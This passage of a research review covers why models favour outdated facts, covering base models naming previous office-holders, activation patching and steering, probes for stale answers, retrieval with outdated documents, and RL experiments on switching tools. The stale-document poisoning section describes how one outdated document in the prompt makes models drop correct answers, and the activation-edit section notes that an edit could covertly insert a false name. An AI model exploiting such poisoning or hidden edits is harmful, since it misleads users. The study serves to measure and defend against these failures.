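Those changes were abrupt. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, studied gradual drift by varying the mass of four simulated bodies along a noisy wave. Their agent learns successor features, which predict what it will encounter rather than how much reward it will get. It combines these predictions with a separate list of reward weights to estimate values. It also keeps a chain of up to nine copies of the network weights behind the predictions. The first copy, u₁, learns from experience, and each later copy moves towards its neighbours:

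uₖ ← uₖ + ηₖ[gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)]

The rates η and g get smaller along the chain, so later copies change more slowly. The last copy also decays slightly towards zero. The fast and slow copies influence each other, so the slow ones keep pulling the fast one back towards what they have retained.

Agents with such a chain learned more efficiently than agents that reinitialised parts of their networks, and six or more copies worked better than three. Continual backpropagation had kept Dohare and colleagues' ant learning, but here it generally failed to improve on an unmodified agent and collapsed on the humanoid body. Chua and colleagues conclude that under gradual change, an agent's main difficulty is keeping what it has learned rather than staying able to learn.

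That conclusion may not hold over longer periods. Their runs with simulated bodies lasted two million steps, whereas Dohare and colleagues' ant improved for about three million before its performance collapsed, so loss of plasticity may not have had time to appear. The masses also changed in a repeating wave, which rewards an agent for remembering. When the drift did not repeat, the chain still made learning more stable, but successor features lost their advantage over ordinary value estimates on the two most complex bodies.

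## Language models that name the previous office-holder

Unlike the simulated walker, a language model with fixed weights gets no regular check on its answers. Its training text covers many years and is often undated. Articles from 2011 call Nicolas Sarkozy the president of France, while articles from 2013 give that title to François Hollande. Suppose a model trained on both sets of articles in 2014 names Sarkozy as the current president. It may never have learned the newer fact, in which case it needs new information, or it may have learned both and favour the older one, in which case it only needs to use the newer one.

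Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to tell these cases apart. They use the term parametric temporal conflict for a model that can produce the newer fact when given a date, yet prefers the older one by default. If q is the question and c is a cue that gives a date when the newer answer was correct, the conditions are:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

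Such a model has a stale prior, but its weights also contain the correction. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict within a model's parametric knowledge from conflicts between that knowledge and the prompt, and from conflicts between two documents in the prompt.

### Counting the conflicts

Hossain and colleagues took 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The handovers involved heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Automatic rules required the predecessor to have served at least 180 days and the successor to have started within 60 days of the predecessor's departure. A manual check of 200 records was unfinished when the paper appeared.

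The experimenters tested four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024, which were neither large nor current by late 2026. These were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. For each handover, the experimenters compared the scores of the two names after a plain question ("Who is the head coach of…?") and a dated one ("As of 2021, who was…?"). A name's score is the average log-probability of its tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes.

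To separate conflict from ignorance, they kept a record only if the newer name scored at least −3 after the dated question. That is an average probability of about 5% per token (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), using the geometric mean. The results were:

| Model | Older name preferred, share of all records | Records that pass the filter | Conflict, share of records that pass | Number of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
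| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 101 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 248 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 481 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 596 |

The first column is weak evidence of conflict because it includes people the model may know nothing about, and a model that picked between the two names at random would score 50%. Even for Llama, only about one in eight of the records on which the model preferred the older name passed the conflict filter. For the smallest Qwen model, about one in 46 did. For the other records, the test did not establish that the model had the newer fact and preferred it when given a date.

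Passing the filter is also fairly weak evidence that the model knows the name. Suppose a name has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.1% and each of the others 50%, because the rest of a name is easy to guess from its start. The geometric mean is 6.3%, so the record passes, although the model would start with that name only once in a thousand attempts. The formal definition also requires the newer name to be much more probable after the dated question, but the count included records where it was more probable by any margin.

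Some apparent conflicts may be accidents of wording. Before filtering, Llama switched its preference from the older name to the newer one on 7.3% of records when the question included a date. The published totals imply that it switched the other way on about 2.8%. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures are 2.4% and 1.9%. A correct date gives no reason to switch to the older name, so the reverse switches show roughly how often rewording alone changes the preference. In the smallest Qwen model, rewording could account for most of the apparent conflicts found before filtering.

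The overlap between models is better evidence that many of the conflicts are real. Before filtering, Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, and the two Qwen models shared 38. Hossain and colleagues tentatively infer that agreement depends more on how recent the training data are than on whether two models belong to the same family. But Mistral and Llama also had more conflicts in total, so chance alone would produce about 38 shared conflicts for them and about 8 for the Qwen pair. Each pair therefore shares about five times as many as chance predicts, which suggests a common cause but doesn't support recency over family as the explanation.

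Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour older facts because the training text repeats them more often, just as the sample average in the first section favoured an option with a long record of success. They did not test this directly, but their results are consistent with it. A conflict requires enough recent text for the model to learn the new name but not enough to outweigh the old one, so most conflicts should involve changes shortly before the training data end. In the three larger models, conflict was most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021, and only Llama, which has more recent training data, still had a substantial rate for 2022–2024.

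### Putting a date in the question

When Hossain and colleagues put a short date such as "In 2021:" before the plain question, the models preferred the newer name in 61–81% of conflict cases. A case counted as a conflict only if a dated question had already produced that preference, so this figure measures how often the effect persists when the wording changes. Across all 8,746 records, the dated question raised the share in which the models preferred the newer name only slightly, from 46–47% to 48–51%.

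Telling the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15–42% of conflict cases. Giving the model a year provides information that the word "current" does not. But the experimenters knew when each new office-holder had taken over and chose a year within that person's term. Someone who doesn't know whether the office-holder has changed can only supply today's date, which may be later than anything in the training data.

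The models also rarely gave either name when they could write freely. On held-out conflict cases, they gave the older name in at most 10% of answers to the plain question, and the newer name in 1–15% of answers when the date was added. They often described the post instead of naming anyone, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." These experiments therefore measure which of two names a base model assigns a higher probability, not how often a chatbot would give a user the wrong one.

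### Changing the model's activations

To find where in the network the date changes the preference, Hossain and colleagues used activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes an input, layer by layer. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the dated question and save the activations at one layer for the last token of the question.
2. Run it on the plain question, and replace the activations at the same layer and position with the saved ones.
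3. Let the run continue and check which name the model now prefers.
4. Repeat for every layer.

Patching at the best layer switched the preference to the newer name in 72–85% of cases. Patches in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), Pham, Borkakoty and Hou used the same technique to locate conflicting facts in a model's parametric knowledge, with invented biographies instead of real handovers.

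The older fact could be stored much earlier than those late layers. In Llama, patching worked best at the very last layer, where the activations directly determine the next token, so a patch there mostly copies the start of the answer from the other run. This shows that the choice between the names has been made by that point, but not where the facts are stored.

A second experiment tested whether one fixed change could have the same effect as the date. If h(q) is the list of activations at a chosen layer for the plain question, and h(q, c) the list for the dated one, the average change due to the date is

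Δ = average of [h(q, c) − h(q)]

The experimenters then added a multiple of Δ to the activations for the plain question. For comparison, they added a random vector of the same length. If the random vector had worked equally well, the direction of the change would not have mattered. These are the shares of conflict cases in which the preference switched to the newer name:

| Model | Date before the question | Adding the average change | Adding a random vector |
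|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 38% | 31% |

The direction clearly matters in the Qwen models, but in Mistral the advantage over a random vector is only five percentage points. Random vectors switched 18–31% of preferences, which suggests that many were close to ties and could be switched by almost any disturbance. The average change also reflects everything else that differs between the two questions, including "was" in place of "is". A vector made from past-tense questions without a date would show how much of the effect comes from the date.

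When Δ was calculated from one set of organisations and countries and tested on others, the edit switched the model's preference in 32–54% of conflict cases, but also in 15–21% of records without a conflict. Adding Δ at the third or fourth layer worked at least as well as adding it at the layer where patching worked best, so the best layer for patching is a poor guide to where to edit. Hossain and colleagues treat the edit only as a way to study the model, because adding a date works better.

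### Detecting an outdated answer

A correction that damages good answers should be applied only to bad ones, which must first be identified. Hossain and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to recognise questions with a conflict. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question with a conflict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question without one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The probes scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on organisations and countries that were not in their training data. At the threshold they chose, Llama's probe flagged 85 of 1,337 questions. Only 13 of the flagged questions had a conflict, and the probe missed another 74 that did.

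In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) report much better results, with probe scores of 0.83–0.95 on six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on signs of truthfulness scored at most 0.57 on average. Both teams tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on which Elbadry and Heakl's probes scored 0.93, compared with 0.60 for the other team's.

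The probes had different tasks. Elbadry and colleagues wanted to detect facts that had changed after the model's training data ended, so the newer answer could not be in the weights. Their questions also named a year, and their probe read the activations after the model had begun to answer. Hossain and colleagues asked plain questions with no year, and their probe had to detect, before the model produced an answer, that the weights held two competing ones.

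The year in a question is a strong clue to whether the fact has changed since training. A question about 2026 is more likely to involve a new office-holder than one about 2023. Because of this, Elbadry and colleagues used only questions about years after each model's training data ended, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. The year is still a clue within that period, because later years allow more time for a change.

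A further test is offered as proof that the probe detects the model's own state of knowledge. It compared pairs of models on facts that had changed after the first model's training data ended but before the second's did. Given identical prompts, the first model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. However, each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff, so a probe that had learned only which years were likely to be out of date for its model could also pass. Training a probe on one model's activations with the other model's labels would help distinguish these explanations.

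When asked about posts that had changed hands, the six chat models in Elbadry and colleagues' data gave 850 answers that named a past holder and 2,139 that matched no recorded holder. In 454 of the 850, the person had left before the model's training data ended. Llama-2, for example, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left before its cutoff of September 2022. These 454 answers resemble the cases that Hossain and colleagues studied, because a later name could have been in the training text. Uncertainty was a poor warning sign, since the models gave about 31% of such answers more confidently than their median correct answer.

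### The model's idea of the current year

The correct answer to "Who is president?" depends on the date, and a language model has no clock. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the year a model treats as the present in two ways. They asked it for the current year, and they had it continue phrases such as "In 2020 there" to find the first year at which it gave more probability to present and future verbs than to past ones. In 13 base models, the year implied by the verbs was on average about 10 months from the end of the training data.

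When asked for the current year before chat training, two OLMo2 models gave average answers between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023. After the first stage of chat training, both answered 2023 every time. Base models like those of Hossain and colleagues may therefore have no stable estimate of the current date when answering present-tense questions, so a wrong estimate could account for part of their preference for the older name.

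A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can correct the year a model states, but not everything that depends on it. When Van Adrichem and colleagues named 351 different years in such prompts, the stated year changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by the verbs matched in only 1.7%. A model can give today's date correctly and still write as if the date were the end of its training data.

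A model's answer about its own training cutoff is also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a developer's cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, while the model's own answer was April 2024. A system that used that answer to decide which questions needed a search would have set the cutoff nine months too early.

### Editing the weights

Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to one question while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Hossain and colleagues discuss two methods, ROME and MEMIT, but did not test them, so their work doesn't show whether editing resolves a conflict between two stored facts.

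Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether editing models could correct the current year in their output. Edits aimed at the stated year changed it, and edits aimed at the verbs brought the year the verbs implied to within six years of the target in eight models. But the verb edits hardly affected the stated year, and no edit corrected both. Further training on text with shifted dates did no better, since the verbs matched the target year in only one of eight models.

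If the same is true of office-holders, the model could still name the old president in other answers, such as who will host the next state visit, after an edit to its answer to "Who is the president of France?" Someone also has to notice each change of office-holder and make the edit. An edit can insert a false name as easily as a true one. Hossain and colleagues warn of this danger for their activation edit, which would leave no trace in the answer.

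### Retrieval, and documents that are out of date

Most deployed chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval, rather than editing weights. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC news. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all scored above 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right source. In a comparison with search switched off, accuracy was 51–61%.

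These models are much more capable than the ones Hossain and colleagues tested, and the results show that search can supply recent facts reliably. They don't show whether search corrects an outdated expectation, because a model seldom has expectations about the details of that morning's news. The questions were also well formed, and accuracy fell to between 19% and 70% when Suzgun and colleagues inserted subtle false premises. A person whose knowledge is out of date could easily include such a premise in a question.

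Retrieval can also replace a correct answer with an outdated one. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to government agencies for four decades. The researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly without help and asked them again with one outdated document in the prompt.

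When an outdated document appeared under a neutral heading that gave its year, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. The higher figures partly measure obedience to that instruction, so the lower ones are better evidence that models give up correct knowledge too readily. When the document was up to date, models followed it in 97–100% of trials. The next section shows that further training can also change how readily a model abandons its prior for what the prompt says.

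Larger and newer models also give outdated answers. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers (89%) when shown one outdated document. This is close to the rates for Qwen-72B (85%) and Llama-70B (91%) when they were instructed to follow the document, so it may also reflect obedience. Without documents, all 12 models in the main comparison did worse on recent medical reversals than on old ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, got 87% of the recent ones right and all or nearly all of the old ones. The recent questions may be harder, and the test cannot distinguish wrong answers caused by ignorance from those caused by conflicting information.

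None of these studies tests for parametric temporal conflict in the largest current models. Patching requires access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give. But anyone can turn off search, ask a closed model the same question with and without a date, and compare the answers.

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often the documents are out of date. Suppose a model is right with probability p without documents, always follows an up-to-date document, and abandons a correct answer with probability s when the document is outdated. Suppose also that an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer. If a share d of the documents is outdated, accuracy with retrieval is (1 − d) + dp(1 − s), which exceeds p only if

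d < (1 − p)/(1 − p + ps)

With s = 0.37, a model that is right 60% of the time benefits from the documents as long as fewer than 64% of them are outdated. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 23%. A more accurate model therefore needs a smaller share of outdated documents to benefit, unless it also becomes better at rejecting them.

Language models often don't reject an outdated document based on its date alone. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same historical document and dated the question either before or after the document's advice lapsed. Changing the question's date made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice had lapsed, Qwen-72B switched to the newer answer in all 50 cases. Llama-70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. The smaller models improved less.

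The weak response to dates alone may not be a failure of reasoning. Advice from 2015 may still be valid in 2026, and a prompt that contains only the two dates doesn't show whether it is. The model would have to rely on its parametric knowledge, which retrieval is supposed to supplement.

A system can also try to keep outdated documents out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by relevance and recency, choosing from sets of one up-to-date document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates it made little difference, and incorrect dates could favour the outdated documents. For an office-holder, the useful date is the day the term ended, which an article written during that term cannot contain.

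## Small language models whose prior is known exactly

Nobody knows exactly how strongly a commercial language model's training text supports an old fact, so nobody can calculate how much contrary evidence should overturn it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by writing all the training text themselves. They trained small language models from scratch on a simple game in which the researchers could calculate the correct belief at every move. They then trained the models with outcome-reward RL and measured its effect on how readily the models abandoned a familiar action that had stopped working.

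RL might strengthen a model's tendency to take the familiar action, since that action earns most of the rewards. But switching at the right moment also earns rewards, so RL might instead make the model more responsive to failure.

### When to stop trying the key

The player is in a room where one to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. Sometimes, however, the lock has changed, and then the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", so one failure with the key could mean that the key jammed or that the lock has changed. The player earns a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit.

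Let ν be the probability that the lock has changed, and k the number of times the key has failed. If the lock has changed, k failures are certain. If it hasn't, their probability is 0.2ᵏ, because a working key fails one time in five. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the lock has changed:

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν)0.2ᵏ)

Each failure multiplies the odds of a changed lock by five. With ν = 0.05, the odds start at 1:19 and rise to 5:19, 25:19 and 125:19. The belief is therefore 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

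On the last attempt, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer is the better bet if

π > 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44

The threshold is below one half because the hammer always works on a changed lock, whereas the key sometimes fails on a normal one. With ν = 0.05, the player should use the key again after one failure and the hammer after two. If locks change 30% of the time, the player should be 68% sure after one failure that the lock has changed, and so should switch to the hammer immediately.

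This threshold holds only for the last attempt. A player with two attempts left can use each tool once, and the order doesn't affect the chance of winning. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore set tight limits of four to seven moves. Six moves, for instance, are just enough to pick up both tools, fail twice with the key, make one more attempt and leave.

### Base models that reproduce the correct belief

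The training data consisted of 9 million games played by a scripted program. The program was given the rates at which locks changed and keys jammed, but not which locks had changed. It tried the key first, and after k failures it switched to the hammer with probability π(k). This suits the experiment because a model that imitates the program perfectly will give the hammer exactly the probability that the lock has changed. It is not the best way to play, however. After two failures with ν = 0.05, a player on its last attempt wins 57% of the time by always using the hammer, but only 47% of the time by using it in 57% of cases.

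The main models had 10.7 million parameters (adjustable weights) and a vocabulary of 108 tokens. To measure a model's readiness to switch, the experimenters calculated

s(k) = p(hammer) / (p(hammer) + p(key))

from the probabilities that the model gave to each action after k failures. Before RL, these base models matched the correct belief to within two percentage points on average for rules that appeared often in the data. They had also learned that some rules were less reliable than others, and reproduced 95% of the difference that this should make.

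The model's probability of switching rose less with each failure for rules that appeared in only 900 games than for rules that appeared in many more. This is the opposite of the averaging agent in the first section, which responded more slowly the longer its record of success. One likely reason is that more games with a given chest also gave the model more examples of its lock having changed, whereas the agent's long record contained only successes.

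### Reinforcement learning makes the choices more decisive

RL then changed the models' choices as follows:

| Locks that change | Failures of the key | Correct belief | Better last attempt | Probability of the hammer before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

The models became less likely to switch when the key was the better bet and more likely to switch when the hammer was the better bet. This happened in all six combinations of reward scheme and group size that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried. On new problems, RL closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible policy.

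However, the models' probabilities no longer matched the correct belief, because the reward depends only on winning. A model that always picks the better tool gets the highest reward, even though its choices don't reflect how strong the evidence was.

This decisiveness could become a disadvantage if the world changed after training. Suppose locks that used to change 5% of the time began to change 30% of the time. After one failure, the hammer would be the better choice, but RL has cut the model's probability of choosing it from 22% to 10%. On a last attempt, the RL-trained model's chance of winning would be about 30%, compared with 35% for the base model. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not test this case, because locks changed equally often in the training games and during RL.

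### When the training games rarely show the switch

In the experiments so far, the base models already used the hammer fairly often at the right moments. To make that rare, the experimenters mixed in games by a second scripted player, which kept using the key until it had failed four times. By then it was too late to win within the limits used in RL. Depending on the mix, the hammer was chosen in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of the decisions after two failures. Locks still changed 5% of the time, so the bias in the models' prior came from imitating a player that reacted too slowly.

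RL can make this worse because of how the algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), learns. The model attempts each problem several times, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If all four fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

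When the lock has changed, only an attempt that uses the hammer can succeed. If no attempt in the group uses it, they all fail and the model learns nothing. When the lock is normal, suppose that three attempts succeed with the key, while a fourth has two unlucky failures, switches to the hammer and fails. The three successful attempts each have an advantage of 0.25 and the failed attempt has −0.75, so training makes the hammer less likely. If successes with the hammer are too rare, they don't offset this effect.

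When the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, RL made the models even less likely to try the hammer, reducing its small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, whereas the agent in the first section only left a neglected option untried.

Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch tools for all nine rules in the test, 138 for none and only 19 for some. A rule counted as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 0.05, beyond measurement error. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

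In the successful runs, the models seem to have learned a general rule of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that success with any obstacle strengthens a mechanism the network uses for all of them, but they haven't examined the networks to check. Because the rules for the obstacles all had the same structure and rate of change, the experiment can't show whether a model would wrongly switch tools at an obstacle for which persistence is better.

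### Counting the groups that succeed

At intermediate levels of rarity, some runs learned to switch and others with the same settings did not. For example, when roughly 1 in 115 decisions included the hammer, 10 of 30 runs learned to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could estimate the odds of a run learning to switch before training began.

For each problem i, let qᵢ be the probability that a single attempt by the base model switches after two or three failures and wins. The probability that a group of N attempts contains at least one such win is 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ. If the run presents every problem r times, the expected number of successful groups is

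D = Σ r[1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]

They fitted a curve to 400 runs that relates this number to the probability that a run learns more than half of the nine rules:

P = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

About 35 expected successful groups give even odds. With 10, about one run in ten succeeds, and with 80, about nine in ten do.

The number of winning attempts predicts less well, because further wins in the same group add little. Suppose an attempt on a changed lock has a 1% chance of winning with the hammer. If the model makes 256 attempts in 64 groups of four, 2.5 groups will contain a win on average. If it makes all 256 in one group, the chance that the group contains a win is 92%.

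A similar calculation explains why only one run in ten learned to switch with groups of 256, compared with nine in ten with groups of 4 or 16. With groups of 256, the standard 102,400 attempts cover only 400 problems. About 20 of these have a changed lock, and about half of those allow enough moves to use the hammer after two failures. So at most about ten groups can succeed, however often the model tries the hammer. When the experimenters presented the same 400 problems eight times each, the maximum rose to about 80 and all ten runs learned to switch.

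With more training, RL can thus learn an action that it seemed unable to discover. None of the runs with the hammer in 1 of 232 decisions had succeeded on the standard training budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much. The curve predicted 15.1 successes, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks because the 20 runs appear to be among the 400 used to fit the curve. For an action ten times rarer, the formula gives a 50% chance of success at about 40 times the standard budget.

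Continuing a run worked better than restarting. Nine of ten base models learned to switch when each was given one long run. When the experimenters divided the same budget into eight short runs, each starting from the base model, only three of the ten succeeded in any of them. A failed run may still have made some progress, which restarting discards.

Repeating problems helped more than the formula predicts. With the number of groups held constant, success rose from 6 runs in 10 when each problem appeared once to 10 in 10 when each appeared 32 times. The formula uses the base model's chance of success throughout, but that chance rises as the model practises a problem. The chance of a winning switch also rose on separate problems, so the models had not simply memorised the ones they practised.

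Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the training method. The number of successful groups was always a better predictor than the number of winning attempts or of distinct problems solved. But lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser raised the threshold two- or threefold, while changing the model's size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference. The threshold of 35 is therefore specific to this game and training method. Counting successful groups also requires knowing in advance which new action is correct, and a developer who knows that could add examples of it to the training data.

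### Does further training make models stubborn?

Other researchers have tested whether training makes larger models rely more on what they already know, with mixed results. Much of their work is on instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. Instruction tuning uses no rewards, so the count of successful groups doesn't apply to it.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, gave models passages that contradicted well-known facts and measured how often the answers followed the passage. For Llama2-7B, the rate rose from 30% before instruction tuning to 60% early in tuning, then fell to about 35% by the end, while scores on standard benchmarks continued to improve.

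They trace the decline to examples in which the passage repeats a fact the model has already learned. The model needs a passage saying that Emmy loved playing the violin to answer a question about her instrument, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from its weights. Early in training, the model does badly on examples like Emmy's, so they have the most influence and the model learns to use the passage. Once it does well on them, it can reduce its remaining errors by relying on its weights for examples like Einstein's.

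In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that models can become worse at using supplied text. In a 2024 version of the paper, they note that few examples in three tuning datasets depend on such text, and suggest that models therefore learn to give it less weight. That can't be the whole explanation, because Goyal and colleagues still saw a decline when they trained only on examples with supplied text. Adding examples with deliberately false passages helped, but only on tasks similar to those examples.

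The wording of the contradiction also matters. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. They presented a false statement either as one short sentence or as a passage with invented supporting details. These are the shares of answers that followed the false statement:

| Model | Short sentence, base | Short sentence, tuned | Detailed passage, base | Detailed passage, tuned |
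|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% | 37% | 100% | 99% |

Tuning made the models much more resistant to a bare assertion but hardly more resistant to a persuasive passage. Part of the difference may come from the test's format. The bare-assertion prompt stated a falsehood, such as that Afghanistan's official language is French, then repeated the sentence without its last word. A base model that merely continues the repetition will fill in "French". The tuned models also received the text without the chat formatting they normally use.

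Pandere and colleagues found that largely the same parts of the network influenced the choice before and after tuning, but with different strengths. Switching off five components that favoured the supplied text made Gemma's base model follow the false sentence 83 percentage points less often. Instruction tuning therefore seems to adjust an existing balance between prompt and memory, at least in models of this size.

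These researchers disagree about whether resistance is a fault. Goyal and colleagues count an answer that follows a false passage as a success, because users need to be able to supply new facts. Pandere and colleagues think it is sensible for a model to resist an unsupported falsehood. As with retrieved documents, the right response depends on how often the supplied text is true, which neither experiment sets. In the game with the key, the right response can be determined from the rates at which locks change and keys jam.

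The training examples can also make a model rely too much on the supplied text. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models that trained with more supporting text answered better when the text was right but were generally less accurate when it was missing or wrong.

The evidence that RL itself causes stubbornness comes mainly from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which altered familiar mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. In its version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the rabbits were permanently infertile, so their number should have stayed constant. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering, treated the infertility as temporary and gave the familiar growing sequence.

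Qwen3-235B answered 65% of the altered puzzles correctly without extended reasoning and 38% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% either way. These comparisons switch reasoning on and off in the same model, so they don't measure the effect of training. Jang and colleagues also compared separately trained models and found less consistent differences. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3, scored 51% against V3's 54%, a difference within the margin of error. QwQ-32B scored 38%, better than its counterpart without reasoning training, which scored 30%.

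Jang and colleagues give more weight to a score that counts only attempts in which another language model judged that the conditions had been understood. R1 did clearly worse than V3 on that measure, scoring 52% to V3's 66%. They acknowledge that they did not identify which part of RL might be responsible. Cutting the reasoning short raised Qwen3-32B's score on altered competition problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered its score on the originals from 75% to 31%. The models date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how newer ones behave.

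In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning could reduce a model's dependence on familiar actions. They asked Gemma 2 models to choose repeatedly among buttons with different average rewards. With ten buttons and 50 turns, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons and larger models tried 65%. The models tended to settle early on the best button they had already tried. The smallest also tended to copy whichever choice appeared most often in its history, even if its reward was low.

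After RL, the share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12%. When the history contained no more than ten repetitions of a choice, the model copied that choice 35% of the time, down from 70% before RL. The share of buttons tried fell at first and rose only with further training. RL may have initially strengthened existing habits and changed them only after enough successes with other actions, but Schmied and colleagues did not test this explanation. A bonus reward for trying new buttons increased exploration further.

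Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that RL can have either effect because it favours whatever earns rewards, provided the model already tries it often enough. This fits the button results, where trying alternatives earned rewards. It could also explain the results on the altered puzzles if the models had trained mostly on problems where the familiar solution was correct. But nobody has counted the successful groups in those reasoning models' training, so for them the explanation is still a conjecture.

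### From small models to pretrained ones

The models in the main experiments had at most 85 million parameters and were trained only on the game. They faced one kind of conflict, in which a familiar tool repeatedly failed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested only variants of GRPO. The game offers just two tools for each obstacle, so a model that stops using the key has only one other tool to try. A software agent whose usual command has stopped working may have to find the replacement itself, as the next section describes.

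As a first step towards more realistic models, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. They described the game in ordinary English and told the model that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. The final version switched after one failure in 95% of cases for obstacles where its prior was weak and 74% where it was strong. Training after the base stage had made the model more likely to switch after a failure, which suggests that such training does not always make models less responsive to new evidence.

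But switching more readily isn't necessarily better judgement. If locks changed only 5% of the time, as in the main game, a player with one attempt left should not switch after a single failure. Stronger priors also made the model less likely to use the other tool before any failure, so only part of the difference between obstacles reflects how it responded to evidence. The final version of OLMo won only 60% of complete games with normal locks, mostly because it replied with invalid actions. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore could not run RL on it or test whether the count of successful groups applies to a model of that size.

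## Software agents whose working environment has changed

An agent that types commands into a computer terminal and reads the output has thousands of alternatives when a command stops working. Unlike in the game with the key, nobody can calculate how many failures justify trying another. The agent expects certain programs to exist, files to be in certain places and commands to behave in familiar ways. Task instructions rarely mention these things, so the agent usually discovers a mistaken expectation only when its work goes wrong.

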